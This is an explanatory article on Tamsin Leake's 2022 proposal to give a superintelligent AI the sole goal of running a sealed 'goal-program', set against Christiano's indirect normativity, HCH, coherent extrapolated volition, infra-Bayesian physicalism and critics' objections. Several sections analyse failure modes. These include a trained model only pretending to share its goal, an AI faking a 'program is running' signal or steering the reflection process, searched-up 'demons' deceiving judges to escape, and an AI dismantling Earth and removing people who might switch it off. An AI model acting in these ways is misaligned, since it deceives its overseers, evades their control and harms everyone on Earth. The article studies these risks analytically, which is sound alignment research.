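# Tamsin Leake's insulated goal-program: giving an AI the goal of running a sealed program

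## Before 2022: defining an AI's goal by a process of reflection

In 2022 Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher who then wrote under the name carado, proposed building a very powerful AI whose only goal would be to run one fixed program, called the goal-program. The AI would have no reason to alter that program. Inside it, people, or some process standing in for them, would work out what is valuable or simply live it out.

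AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Its classic worry is an AI far more capable than people that pursues a single goal without limit. Such an AI would reshape the world to fit its goal, including any mistakes in it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives two examples. An AI built around a reward button, which users press when it pleases them, might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its own reward. An AI trained to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces. Both AIs achieve the goals their designers gave them, but the designers specified the wrong goals.

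There are two reasons to doubt that anyone can write down the right goal for an AI. First, human values are complicated. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue this in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, using thought experiments in moral philosophy and evidence from moral psychology, the psychology of motivation and neuroeconomics. If value is also fragile, as some alignment researchers believe, then a nearly complete list of what people care about could be nearly worthless, much as a phone number with one wrong digit is. How fragile value is remains disputed. Second, we may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, so a list we wrote now could leave out things we have yet to discover.

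Even a perfect goal is not enough if the AI doesn't pursue it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing an objective that captures what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of getting a system that pursues that objective. Inner alignment is difficult because machine learning selects systems by how well they perform in training, and a system can perform well while pursuing a different objective. If programmers train a system on mazes where the exit is always green, it may come to aim at green things, and its training score would be the same as if it aimed at exits. Programmers choose the objective used for scoring but have no direct control over the objective the trained system ends up with.

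Indirect normativity is an approach to the outer problem. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* page defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. The designers write down a procedure that would find the right goal, and define the AI's goal as the result of that procedure.

### Christiano's construction

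For years this was only a slogan. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tried to turn it into a formal goal. A formal goal is written as mathematics or code, so its meaning does not depend on how an AI interprets words. Christiano did not think the result was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without any restrictions.

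The construction begins with researchers collecting high-resolution data about a real person. The definition then picks out the simplest system that would match the data, as *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on value learning, explains. Simplicity matters because infinitely many systems fit any finite record. For example, a list of the recorded responses fits perfectly but can't be used to predict how the person would respond to anything new. The hope is that the simplest system that fits works the way the person does.

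This definition picks out something close to an upload, a person's mind running as software (Leake's posts call one an "em"). Nobody has to build the upload, because the definition only has to determine which one is meant, just as "the largest prime below a trillion" determines a number that most people have never computed.

A slightly wrong model of a brain could behave like a badly injured one. But if small errors in the model produce large errors in behaviour, the behavioural data will quickly rule out the faulty models. For errors that show up in the data, I find this a convincing reply to the worry that minds are too delicate for this approach.

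It helps less against errors that would emerge only after centuries of thought, and the construction later requires that much thought.

The definition places this mathematical person in a hypothetical setting with vast computing power, as much time as they like and the ability to create virtual copies of themselves. They can study ethics for millennia, set copies to work on separate questions, or design wiser successors and hand the task over to them. At the end they report a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a number for how good it is. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the utility of a world as how good one would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI's goal is to make the utility of the real world as high as possible.

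The process can return a single number instead of a utility function. The number's definition refers to the world the AI acts in, and the AI acts to make the number large. The designers then don't have to decide in advance what form human values take. This may matter because *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. If some are, a reflective person might refuse to put every world on one scale, and a scheme that requires a utility function would force them to do it anyway.

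The copies later became the core of a separate idea of Christiano's called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies. Asked whether a city should build a dam, the person might pass the geology to one copy and the effects on farmers downstream to another, and the copy with the geology might split its question again. If $H$ is the person's way of answering a question $q$ with a helper at hand, then

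$$\mathrm{HCH}(q) = H(q, \mathrm{HCH}).$$

The helper is the whole scheme over again. HCH is an idealization, since without some limit on depth the tree of copies never ends.

### Acting on an estimate

Christiano's definition is precise in that it amounts to code that would eventually return the utility value. The code would take far too long to run, so the AI has to estimate the value.

A good deal is easy to estimate. Nobody needs to simulate a thousand years of anyone's reflection to guess that it would not end in a request for a solar system of smiley faces. The hope behind the construction is that if people can reason about where the process would lead, an AI at least as intelligent can do so too, partly by watching people and asking them questions. *Superintelligence 21* describes the general form of such an agent. It has probabilities for possible worlds and, given each world, probabilities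 for which values are correct, and it chooses the action with the highest expected value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid w)\, U(w).$$

Here $a$ is an action, $w$ a world that might result, and $U$ a utility function that the reflection process might return.

Suppose the AI is considering whether to drain a wetland to build a data centre. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the process would score draining at −50 and a 20% chance that it would score it at +30. Leaving the wetland alone scores 0. Draining has an expected score of −34, so the AI leaves the wetland alone. But if it could first find out which score is right, it would drain only if the score was +30, and its expected score would rise from 0 to +6. It therefore has a reason to learn more about human values before acting, provided that learning lowers the expected score by less than 6.

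This also changes what the AI gains from deceiving people. A reinforcement learner rewarded for hearing the word "friendly" gains by tricking someone into saying it, but if an AI treats the word as evidence about a hidden quantity, the trick only makes that evidence less reliable. This protection depends on the AI correctly modeling what the word is evidence of. An AI that learned to predict the word itself would have the same incentive to deceive as the reinforcement learner.

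Although the AI never has to run the process in principle, estimating its result well enough might take an enormous amount of computation. An AI with no other constraint might turn everything within reach into computronium, matter rearranged to do as much computing as possible, just to pin down its goal. This would destroy the world before the AI knew whether its goal called for that. A well-built AI ought to foresee this problem, since it can already guess that the reflecting person would object, but this safeguard depends on how accurate its early guesses are.

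Another problem is that the hypothetical person has enough computing power to model the AI that will receive their answer. The AI's decisions would then influence what the person sees, and the AI might choose them so that the person settles on a goal that is easy to maximize. The natural defence is to seal the process, so that it takes no input from the AI, runs no copy of it and delivers its answer without seeing the AI that receives it. The person inside might still choose to model the AI once they understood how to do so safely, so the seal depends on their judgement as well as on the design.

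A blunter objection is that relying on a large number of hypothetical uploads is a roundabout way to solve a problem that living researchers could work on now. The construction does save those researchers some work, because they can define a good setting for reflection and leave the conclusions open. But they have to get that setting right the first time and pick someone able to use it.

Christiano later moved away from the 2012 version. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) defines utility through people living in the real world under an AI's protection. Each of them can delegate to people they trust, including later versions of themselves, who can delegate in turn, until someone understands enough to judge the far future. The AI then has to predict fairly ordinary people, which it should do better than predicting a lone mind in an endless computation. This definition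 also avoids relying on the judgment of hypothetical people so unlike real ones that their conclusions might differ from ours.

### Humanity's reflection

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is older than Christiano's 2012 construction, starts from everyone rather than from one person. The AI would work out what humankind would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wish to be and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. In the simplest case, a man asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B. Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might offset a weak and muddled one of 60%. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI calls a programmer,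 suspends itself or shuts down rather than guessing. In a mailing-list message of June 2004, Yudkowsky added that the extrapolated volition might choose to replace the process that computes it.

The long reflection has the same aim but leaves the work to living people. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. An AI could guard this period without deciding its outcome. In the online discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a respondent from ARC's side favours that role and reports never having seen a proposal to replace ordinary moral deliberation with AI "that didn't seem really bad". This is a serious objection to any scheme that moves the deliberation into a computer,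 including Leake's, but it is an expert's impression of past proposals and doesn't show that every future one must fail.

### Running a process and pursuing its output

Suppose designers have a reflection process they trust, written as a program. They can give an AI the goal of running the program, or the goal of achieving whatever the program would output. These goals sound alike but lead to very different behaviour. For example, an AI whose goal is to run a particular slow program that computes the millionth digit of pi has to go through every step, and has no use for the result. An AI whose goal is to report the digit will use a faster method or look it up.

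In Bostrom's account of indirect normativity, the AI carries out a process to find out what our goals are and then satisfies them. A footnote mentions the alternative of motivating the AI only to satisfy the goals that the process would output, so that it runs the process only as far as that helps. A good argument for this alternative is that the process might contain simulated people, whose treatment matters morally. An AI that cares only about the output can look for a kinder way to find it, or reason its way to the answer without simulating anyone. An AI whose final goal is to run the process has to run it as written, whatever the people inside go through.

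Christiano's construction uses the output of a reflection process to define the AI's goal, and so does QACI, the proposal that Leake developed within months of the goal-program. In coherent extrapolated volition, too, the extrapolation is meant to guide what the AI does in the world. Under the goal-program plan, the AI's goal is only to run the program. If the program finished by printing a flawless utility function, the AI would have no reason to act on it, so any benefit of the plan has to occur inside the program while it runs.

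## The 2022 proposal: an AI that only wants to run a program

Leake described the goal-program plan in two short posts on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. She wrote them for the first blog post day of Refine, which its LessWrong page describes as a conceptual research incubator hosted by Conjecture, an AI safety company. The day was 12 August 2022, going by a round-up posted on 13 August by Adam Shimi, who ran the programme. It followed a week of readings and exercises on doing conceptual research well. The posts are informal sketches with no mathematics. One gives the plan and the argument for it, and the other lists software that could go into a goal-program. Leake claimed only that the plan felt more tractable than most others she had seen.

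The plan is for some people to build a very intelligent AI whose basic goal is to run a given program, and for others to write that program so that running it leads to something good. This is attractive because the people writing the program don't have to outwit a superintelligence.

Suppose the designers have a neural network that rates how good life is in a simulated world and is right most of the time. If a superintelligence had the goal of making the real world score as highly as possible, it would look for the arrangement of matter with the highest rating. That might well be a bizarre arrangement that the network misjudges, and the designers would have to find every such arrangement before the AI did. If the network is instead part of a goal-program, the outer AI isn't trying to raise its ratings, so a network that is only roughly friendly might be good enough.

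A goal written as a program is also a formal goal. Leake has since argued that a superintelligence given an informal goal could pick whichever interpretation is easiest to satisfy.

### Why the AI would leave the program alone

The AI wants to run this program, and an altered version would be a different program. Altering it therefore gets the AI no closer to its goal, just as reading an abridgement of *War and Peace* gets no one closer to reading the whole book.

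The AI might still run variants for some other purpose. Leake answers that this would use computing power and supposedly bring no gain, so the AI has no reason to run one for long. But it may have a reason to run one briefly, because an AI about to run a program for billions of years would sensibly test its hardware first. If the program contains uploads, even a short test contains people.

The AI could also steer an unaltered program through the data it feeds in. One way to prevent this is to make the program fully deterministic and give it no input. Conway's Game of Life is a simple case. It is a grid of black and white squares with a rule that turns each grid into the next, and from a given starting grid the thousandth grid is always the same, whether a laptop computes it or a machine the size of a planet. In general, if $s_t$ is the state of the program at step $t$ and $f$ is its rule,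 then

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t).$$

The designers choose $f$ and the starting state $s_0$, and that settles every later state before the AI takes its first action. The AI decides only how far along the sequence the run gets. With an input $x_t$ at each step, the rule becomes

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t),$$

and an AI with any influence over $x_t$ has influence over what comes after it.

This is a good argument if the AI has the goal its designers intended. An AI with a slightly different goal, such as receiving a signal that the program is running, would do better to fake the signal. Readers soon pointed out that Leake's two posts don't explain how to build an AI with the right goal.

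### Letting the program see the world

A program with no input contains only what its designers wrote into it. Leake expects the AI to take the world apart, and anyone the designers left out of the program would then be gone. Ideally, she would therefore give the program the state of the world from before the AI changed anything, so that it might be able to reconstruct the people who lived there.

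Somebody has to supply this input, and the obvious candidate is the AI, which could tamper with the record of the past. The designers could define the input as the true state of the world at a certain moment, so that a forged record would not count. But nobody can measure the whole Earth exactly, so the AI would have to choose an estimate. Suppose two reconstructions fit the evidence equally well, one with a village in a remote valley and one with the valley empty. If the empty valley takes less computation to simulate, an AI that wants to run as many steps as possible will choose it.

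The designers could instead record the data before they switch the AI on and write it into the program as a constant. This would keep the program sealed, but they could include only what they could record, and no existing instrument can scan eight billion people.

Leake also suggests making the goal-program able to run on quantum computers. This might make it possible to simulate the Earth again, and it would get more computing out of the same universe if quantum computers can efficiently solve problems that ordinary ones can't. But it needs care, because a quantum computation is deterministic only until someone measures it, and the result is usually random. If the program's later steps depend on that result, an AI that prefers a particular result could keep restarting the run until it gets it.

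### Turning the Earth into computronium

Leake expects an AI that only wants to run a program to destroy everything and fill the universe with computronium. If the AI wants to run as much of the program as it can, every extra kilogram of matter helps, because the AI can turn it into computing hardware or fuel. The AI also has a reason to get rid of people, since they are made of usable matter and might try to switch it off. Limiting the program to a fixed number of steps would not fully remove these incentives, because more hardware and fewer people would still raise the chance of reaching the last step.

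She accepts this. She hopes that people, or at least their values, will survive inside the goal-program, and that they will be satisfied enough with deciding what runs on all that hardware. People surviving is very different from only their values surviving. If the program contains uploads of everyone, then on some views of personal identity nobody has died. If it contains only software that roughly represents human values, everyone has died and something they might have approved of continues.

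Some people would lose out even if they were uploaded. Leake later distinguished between values about what the whole cosmos should be like and values about the kind of place one wants to live in. A goal-program can satisfy the second kind. But someone who cares about the actual Amazon rainforest, and not only about the experience of walking through it, would lose it permanently.

In return, Leake's plan addresses a worry about other companies. Suppose a careful group builds a safe AI that leaves the world much as it is. Six months later a less careful company, Facebook in Leake's example, builds an AI that destroys the world. If the safe AI can't prevent this, it has only delayed the destruction by six months. Leake's AI would prevent it by turning everything into computronium to run its program, leaving no company to build a rival. This would also destroy the physical world, as people feared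 the other company's AI would. The plan works only if Leake's AI comes first or is strong enough to defeat any AI that came before it.

The trade looks better to someone who expects the world to end soon anyway. Leake does, and in later comments on her own and similar schemes she gives this as one of the main reasons for moving reflection into a computed process. She argues that in the real world OpenAI or someone else eventually kills everyone, while people inside such a process have essentially as long as they want. Someone who thinks humanity has a good chance of avoiding such a disaster over the next century has much less reason to give up the Earth.

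Leake also mentions a technical advantage. An AI in the real world is part of the world it is trying to change, which makes it hard to define what choosing well means. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the difficulty with two characters. Alexei treats the universe as a function and looks for the input that gives the best result. Emmy lives inside the universe, so she is smaller than it and her choice is part of it. Leake points out that the goal-program is smaller than the AI that runs it, so the AI may be in Emmy's position only when it thinks about the outside world.

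That makes the goal easier to state, because the designers can write out a program in full, which nobody can do for the universe. But the goal is harder to pursue than it first seems, because whether the program is running depends on physical machines that are part of the same world as the AI, or part of the AI itself.

### What could go inside

The second post lists parts for the program, some of which are minds. Ems, or uploads, could judge how well a situation satisfies human values, and uploaded alignment researchers could continue their research inside the program. Leake's "elves" are neural networks, or patchworks of software that include them, which roughly represent human values or have some human skills. She would use elves if brain scanning was not available in time, and might also use them where running ems carried a greater s-risk (a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale).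 Whether elves could suffer too depends on how they work, and a patchwork good enough to stand in for a person might be enough like a person to matter morally.

Leake suggests giving the minds shared environments to work in, which could be anything from a programming tool to a full 3D world. For a good life afterwards, she proposes "utopia infrastructure", software that would support any number of people living together for a very long time, possibly forever. She had already designed something like this for a video game that she later dropped.

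Other parts produce worlds or inspect them. A program search goes through possible programs one by one, looking for worlds, minds or tools that meet some criterion. An observer program takes a slice of a computation, typically a simulated world, and lets an em or an elf examine and perhaps edit it.

Leake warns that a search covering enough programs will find some that contain "demons", meaning intelligent agents with aims of their own. Such an agent might work out that someone is judging its world and show the judge something that gets the world accepted or lets the agent escape. Leake says the goal-program must either thoroughly clean whatever it takes from a search or skip programs that contain demons. She doesn't say how to recognize these programs. Insulation doesn't help, because it protects the goal-program only from the outer AI, so a search that finds a hostile superintelligence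 brings back the problem that insulation was meant to remove. When a related danger came up in her later work, she suggested that the researchers inside could avoid compute-intensive programs, or wait until they had proofs that the ones they wanted to run were safe.

A simulated Earth would be useful if anyone could get one in a reasonable amount of computing time. The program could extract alignment researchers from it without anyone having to invent brain scanning. It could run an alternative history in which something influences AI researchers early on. It could also recover the whole population and give them access to utopia once one was ready. But if the simulated Earth carried on as the real one did, somebody there would soon build a world-destroying AI too, so the program would have to intervene before then.

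A copy of as much of the internet as possible could help the program find the Earth, since it could search possible universes for the one that contains these exact pages. The program could also use the copy to reconstruct human beings, perhaps including particular people.

Leake combines these parts into four outline plans, which she calls naive:

- A group of simulated researchers gets a very long time to solve alignment.
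- Elves go on forever judging the worlds that a program search turns up, keeping the ones that seem good and discarding the ones that seem bad.
- Elves use the copy of the internet to reconstruct ems, who then solve alignment.
- Any of these plans runs with ems or elves watching from a level above, who can stop it or change it.

The plan with simulated researchers relies on the fewest untested ideas, but it needs uploads or something close to them. Leake thinks the endless search might be very vulnerable to demons. Another weakness is that searching is a form of optimization. If elves judge a trillion worlds and keep only the best, they will tend to keep the ones they overrate most, which is a milder form of the problem with the neural network that rates worlds. Keeping every world that passes a modest standard would select less strongly for their mistakes.

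Reconstructing people from the internet looks like the hardest plan to get right. Many different minds could have written the same emails, and the elves, who have only a rough grasp of what people are like, have to pick one. Supervision from above would help with mistakes the supervisors can see, but supervisors who share the elves' blind spots will miss the same mistakes.

Leake also argues that engineers could test and improve many of these parts separately in the usual way, which they can't do with a superintelligence. Living people could, for example, use a shared workspace for a year and report what went wrong. The argument is much weaker for a whole goal-program, because no test can show how a sealed society behaves after a million years, and the outer AI will not let anyone install a correction from outside.

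### A worked example

Leake did not write down a utility function, so the one here is only an illustration. Let the program P simulate a hundred researchers on a campus with a good library, where each step of P is one second of their lives. They study alignment for as long as they like. When they agree that they have solved it, P lets them use the rest of its computing power to build whatever they think best. The AI's utility is the number of steps of P that it faithfully executes:

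$$U = T.$$

The AI could run P in one data centre for a hundred simulated years, which gives a utility of about three billion. Or it could try to convert the solar system, which might give $10^{20}$. Even if it had only a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding and got nothing if it failed, its expected utility would be $10^{11}$, about thirty times the utility of using the data centre, so it tries to convert the solar system.

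Speed matters only to the extent that it affects the total. The AI might spend ten thousand years gathering matter before it runs the second step, and the researchers wouldn't notice the delay, because the second step follows from the first in the same way no matter how long the AI waits.

Every second counts the same to the AI, whether a researcher spends it making a discovery, sleeping or in agony. If all hundred researchers write on the wall that they want to stop, the AI keeps running P. If they produce a perfect theory of alignment in year 400, the AI doesn't apply it to the outside world, which is why P needs its final stage.

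Much now depends on what "faithfully executes" means. If $U$ counts every step that any machine runs, then running the first day a thousand times scores the same as running the first thousand days. The AI would choose whichever was easier. That would probably be repeating one day, because a million machines can run a million copies of it at once, while consecutive days are hard to run in parallel because each starts from the one before. The researchers might then relive the same day forever. To avoid this, $T$ should be the last step that the AI has reached in an unbroken run from the start.

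The AI might also find a shortcut that gives the state at step one million without going through the intermediate steps. This would skip the researchers' lives, so the definition has to require those steps too. But it can't require them in one exact physical form, because ordinary computers constantly reorder and compress what they do. The designers have to decide which differences are harmless, and for a program with people in it, this is partly a question about consciousness. If the definition of a step is too loose, the AI might interpret the moving atoms in a rock as a run of P, and then it wouldn't need to build anything.

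The goal also needs a rule for errors, since hardware sometimes turns a 0 into a 1. If the rule allowed one such error in every billion steps, the AI could choose the errors. Suppose P stops if the researchers vote to end it. Stopping would hold down $U$, so the AI would have a reason to use the allowed errors to change a few votes, and its choices would again affect what happens inside P. The safer definition gives no credit for anything that follows an uncorrected error. An AI with that goal would use some of its computronium to run the same steps several times and compare the results, and P would stop if the researchers voted to end it.

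## What critics said about the goal-program, and the replies

Leake's posts drew only a few comments, but one contained most of the case against the plan. The commenter had once preferred nearly the same design, and for a few years it was a major reason for their interest in decision theory. By 2022 they had concluded that it doesn't work.

This critic had a slightly different plan in mind. They hoped that once the program had worked out its values, the outer AI would adopt them and hand control to the program. Leake's AI never does this, so some of the objections are stronger against the critic's old plan than against hers.

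### Uploads will probably come too late

The critic wrote that nobody has a way of creating the goal-program. The most straightforward version would use an uploaded person, but very capable AI will probably arrive before anyone can make an upload. This looks even more likely now than in 2022, since AI has improved very quickly and nobody has uploaded a person.

Leake's answer was to use elves, her rough software stand-ins for people, but these give the designers less reason to expect a good result. A hundred uploaded researchers can notice a mistake and correct it, as people sometimes do, but elves may not understand enough to recognize that they have made one.

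The designers could also use Christiano's method and have the goal-program search for the person who matches the recorded data, using the outer AI's enormous hardware. But Christiano only had to define this person, whereas a goal-program has to find and run them, and nobody knows how to keep demons out of such a search. The objection therefore still applies to the 2022 version, and QACI was partly an attempt to avoid it.

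### Why not use the upload directly?

If someone does have a faithful imitation of a human, the critic would instead use it to build HCH and let HCH guide an AI in the real world. This would give people an aligned AI without turning the Earth into computronium.

The argument relies on what the critic calls a Goodhart boundary, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Inside the boundary, a judge's ratings are reliable enough to act on. Most people can tell whether a new hospital would be good for their town, but nobody can tell at a glance whether a redesigned nervous system would be good for its owner. Thousands of copies of a person working on the second question might answer it. HCH would extend the boundary, so the AI could safely attempt more.

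HCH may not be able to do this. *Humans Consulting HCH* calls it the best precise model of a person's enlightened judgment, but also "a pretty problematic model". A participant in one online discussion inferred from the record of human institutions that it would be very hard for HCH to work out which contributions had led to a good result. Another replied that much of this difficulty comes from people claiming more credit than they deserve, which copies of one person might have less reason to do.

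Leake later wrote that she didn't see how to design an amplification scheme, which strengthens a person's judgment with copies of that person or help from AI, as HCH does. She preferred to give people as much time as they need to design one themselves. Researchers inside a goal-program could also design one, and they could drop HCH if it worked badly.

Another advantage of the goal-program is that an imitation too crude to supervise a superintelligence might still do reasonably well inside it, because the outer AI isn't trying to exploit the imitation's mistakes. But if the imitation is faithful, most people would surely choose the critic's plan, because they would get to keep the Earth. The goal-program is therefore the better choice only in a narrow range, where the imitation is good enough to be worth running but too poor to guide an AI in the real world.

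### Making an AI want to run a program

The critic then argued that even with a finished goal-program, nobody knows how to build an AI that is motivated to run it. Orthogonal, Leake's later research organization, treats this as a separate task from writing the goal. The task is to design an AI that takes in a formal goal and returns actions that pursue it.

Another reader replied that the answer is known "to a 0th approximation", referring to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021. In this theory, an agent's score depends on which programs the universe runs, so an agent can have "run P" as its goal.

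Infra-Bayesianism is a way of making decisions when none of your hypotheses completely describes the world. Instead of the single probability distribution an ordinary Bayesian agent has over what might be true, an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions. It doesn't rank them by likelihood, and it picks the policy that does best in the worst case. This suits an AI that, like Emmy, can't hold a full model of the universe it lives in.

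A standard reinforcement learner's reward depends on what it observes, whereas a physicalist agent's loss, the quantity it tries to keep low, depends on which programs are running and what they output (Filan's 2022 interview with Kosoy, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*). A physicalist agent therefore gains nothing by forging a signal that P is running.

This needs a definition of "running". On Kosoy's account, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different with a different program output. If 12 × 12 were 150, a calculator working it out would show different digits, but a rock beside it would look the same, so the rock isn't working out 12 × 12. The agent finds itself the same way, by looking for places where the world would change if its own code gave a different answer.

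In symbols, let $\gamma$ be a list of what every program outputs. Many such lists are wrong, but an agent that hasn't done the calculations can't rule them all out. Let $\alpha$ be the set of lists that fit what happens in the physical universe. If every list in $\alpha$ gives the same output for a program, the universe has run it. The agent has a loss function $L(\gamma, \alpha)$ and chooses the policy

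$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi \max_{\theta \in \Theta_\pi} \mathbb{E}_\theta[L(\gamma, \alpha)],$$

where $\Theta_\pi$ is the set of distributions that it considers possible if it follows policy $\pi$. (The theory uses slightly more general objects than distributions.)

Leake's goal fits into this easily. Let $T(\alpha)$ be the last step of P such that every list in $\alpha$ agrees on the state of P at that step and at all earlier ones. One suitable loss function is

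$$L = \frac{1}{1 + T(\alpha)},$$

which is 1 if P never starts and falls towards 0 as P runs for longer.

This closes two of the loopholes in the earlier worked example. The AI can't interpret the moving atoms in a rock as a run of P, because the rock would look the same whatever happened in P. It also gains nothing by running the researchers' first day a thousand times, because the number of copies makes no difference in the theory. Kosoy argues that no one can count copies in general. For example, if a computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, it is unclear whether it is running one copy of a program or two.

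Another loophole remains because the theory detects which programs' outputs the universe has information about, rather than which programs are running, as Soto (2022) points out in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*. Suppose one program looks for a proof that some formal system is consistent and another looks for a contradiction in it. If either succeeds, the other can't. Running only one of them can therefore reveal something about the other's output, and the theory may count both as running. In the same way, if an AI worked out every state of P by some mathematical shortcut, the theory might count P as fully run even though the researchers in it had never lived. The theory doesn't settle whether such a shortcut exists for a program with people in it, or whether any calculation detailed enough to give every second of their lives would amount to simulating them.

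In the original theory, the agent also could never prefer that a program not run, an odd restriction that Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. The agent can't be sure that a program isn't running somewhere, since there might be a finer level of physics it doesn't know about. It plans for the worst case, so it assumes the unwanted program is running no matter what the agent does. This is harmless if the AI's whole goal is to run P, but it means the designers couldn't add a goal of not running programs full of people in agony.

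*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction by changing the rule for inferring which programs run. Under the new rule, though, an agent that starts out thinking any combination of physics and computation is possible will confidently conclude that the two are unrelated.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* names the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining hole. There is no proof that a physicalist agent will, after enough experience, do nearly as well as one that knew the truth from the start. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel had proved no such result, though their ideas suggested a simple one for agents that can find out by experiment, with almost no loss, which universe they are in. An AI that is about to dismantle a planet can't count on such experiments. It is also impossible to compute what the agent should do if it considers every computable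 hypothesis, and efficient methods exist only for much simpler cases.

Working systems are still very basic. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes in which nothing carries over from one choice to the next. In a test with uncertainty that had no known probabilities, it had better worst-case results than classical agents. It also found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box with a million dollars only if it expects the player to leave a second box alone. This is good evidence that the decision rule works in small cases, but the agent has no goals about which programs run.

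Today's most capable systems aren't infra-Bayesian agents. Developers train them, so the problem of inner alignment returns. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists what a solution would need, including a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or states of the world, even if the function is too slow to use in practice. Leake's formal goal could fill that role. Developers would also need tools that describe the algorithms inside a model during training and flag signs that it is only pretending to share the goal. They could then train the model until the flags disappeared. These tools are still a research aim, and no developer can yet confirm that a large model has running P as its only goal. The reply from infra-Bayesian physicalism therefore makes Leake's goal much easier to state, but it doesn't show how to build an AI that has it.

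### Reflection that never ends

The critic also doubted that reflection would produce a goal at all. People can always think further, so reflection may never reach a conclusion. And humanity may not have the kind of goals a strong optimizer needs, such as a utility function that still makes sense when an AI pushes the world to extremes. The critic thought it more likely that people would find a series of approximations, each reliable over a wider range of situations than the last.

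An approximation is dangerous in the hands of an AI that maximizes it, so the critic wanted a mild optimizer instead. The only existing approach they knew of was quantilization. A quantilizer takes a pool of ordinary plans, such as those a sensible person might propose, ranks them by an imperfect score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. This limits the damage that a bad score can do:

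$$P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{quantilizer}) \le \frac{1}{q}\, P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{ordinary plan}).$$

Suppose one in 100,000 ordinary plans is a disaster that scores extremely well. A maximizer will look for that plan. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of choosing it. That chance is higher if the pool of plans contains more such disasters, and the risk builds up over many decisions.

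As another precaution, *Detect Goodhart and shut down* suggests describing the goal in many redundant ways. If the task is to copy a strawberry down to its cells, the designers would describe the copy, the sort of plan that should produce it and the effects it should have afterwards. Descriptions that normally agree may conflict when the AI does something bizarre, and the conflict would signal that the AI should stop.

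*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* challenges a basic assumption of Leake's plan by arguing that safety doesn't require AI systems with long-term goals that we would be happy to see optimized extremely hard, particularly at intermediate levels of capability. Leake's outer AI is such a system. If it were a quantilizer, it would probably run P in a data centre and spare the Earth, because few ordinary plans for running a program involve taking the Earth apart. But the AI would no longer stop a careless company from building something worse, which was one of Leake's main reasons for accepting the loss of the Earth.

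Leake later replied to the doubt about utility functions while defending QACI. She argued that if some actions are better than others, a utility function can express which ones the AI should take. People who decide that maximizing over worlds is a mistake can return a utility function that favours building a corrigible assistant (a superintelligence that lets people correct it), which would then help them find a better scheme. This is a good answer to the claim that utility functions can't express such a preference, but it doesn't remove the danger of strong optimization, because the AI would still be maximizing something and would exploit any error in the definition of "corrigible".

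The goal-program doesn't need this reply, because its AI never has to receive a goal from the people inside. If they reflect for a million years without agreeing on anything, P keeps running and they can go on living in it. The objection is much stronger against QACI, where the AI acts on the answer.

### The physical world and who decides

One reader admitted they had always assumed that people would end up as uploads in a universe of computronium. It hadn't occurred to them that anyone might value the state of the physical world apart from experiencing it. They then thought of bioconservatives, who oppose radical changes to human nature, but didn't expect them to "win the universe". But many people who have never heard of bioconservatism would presumably also object to the destruction of the Earth.

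How much they would lose depends partly on whether a thing differs from a simulation of it. Anyone who accepts infra-Bayesian physicalism must also accept computationalism, the view that there is no difference. Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that people can find this view objectionable or liberating. If computationalism is true, a forest simulated in enough detail is as real as the one it replaces. Even a convinced computationalist, though, would lose whatever the designers failed to record.

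The seal also prevents people in P from affecting the world outside it, which they may want to do. In the comments on *Thought experiment coarse-grained VR utopia*, one reader wrote that a utopia would have to let them become smarter, work on hard ethical questions and have the answers make a difference in the world. Inside P they could do all of this, but their answers would make a difference only there.

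Another reader raised the issue of consent in a comment on Leake's second post. The reader argued that only you can determine how well a situation satisfies your values, and that a world in which some people make the decisions for everyone else "has already been lost". They weren't sure how far Leake's suggestions were an example of this. The plan as she described it clearly is one, since whoever writes P and switches on the AI decides for eight billion people without asking most of them.

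Leake has since defended leaving the reflection to one person or a small group. She argues that if they want everyone's values satisfied, satisfying their values does that. They can also hand the decision to others or design a fairer process. Power might corrupt them, but she thinks they could use the time to find procedures that keep them true to the values they started with. The task is then to find someone smart and reasonable whose values are unlikely to drift, which she considers much easier than writing down human values.

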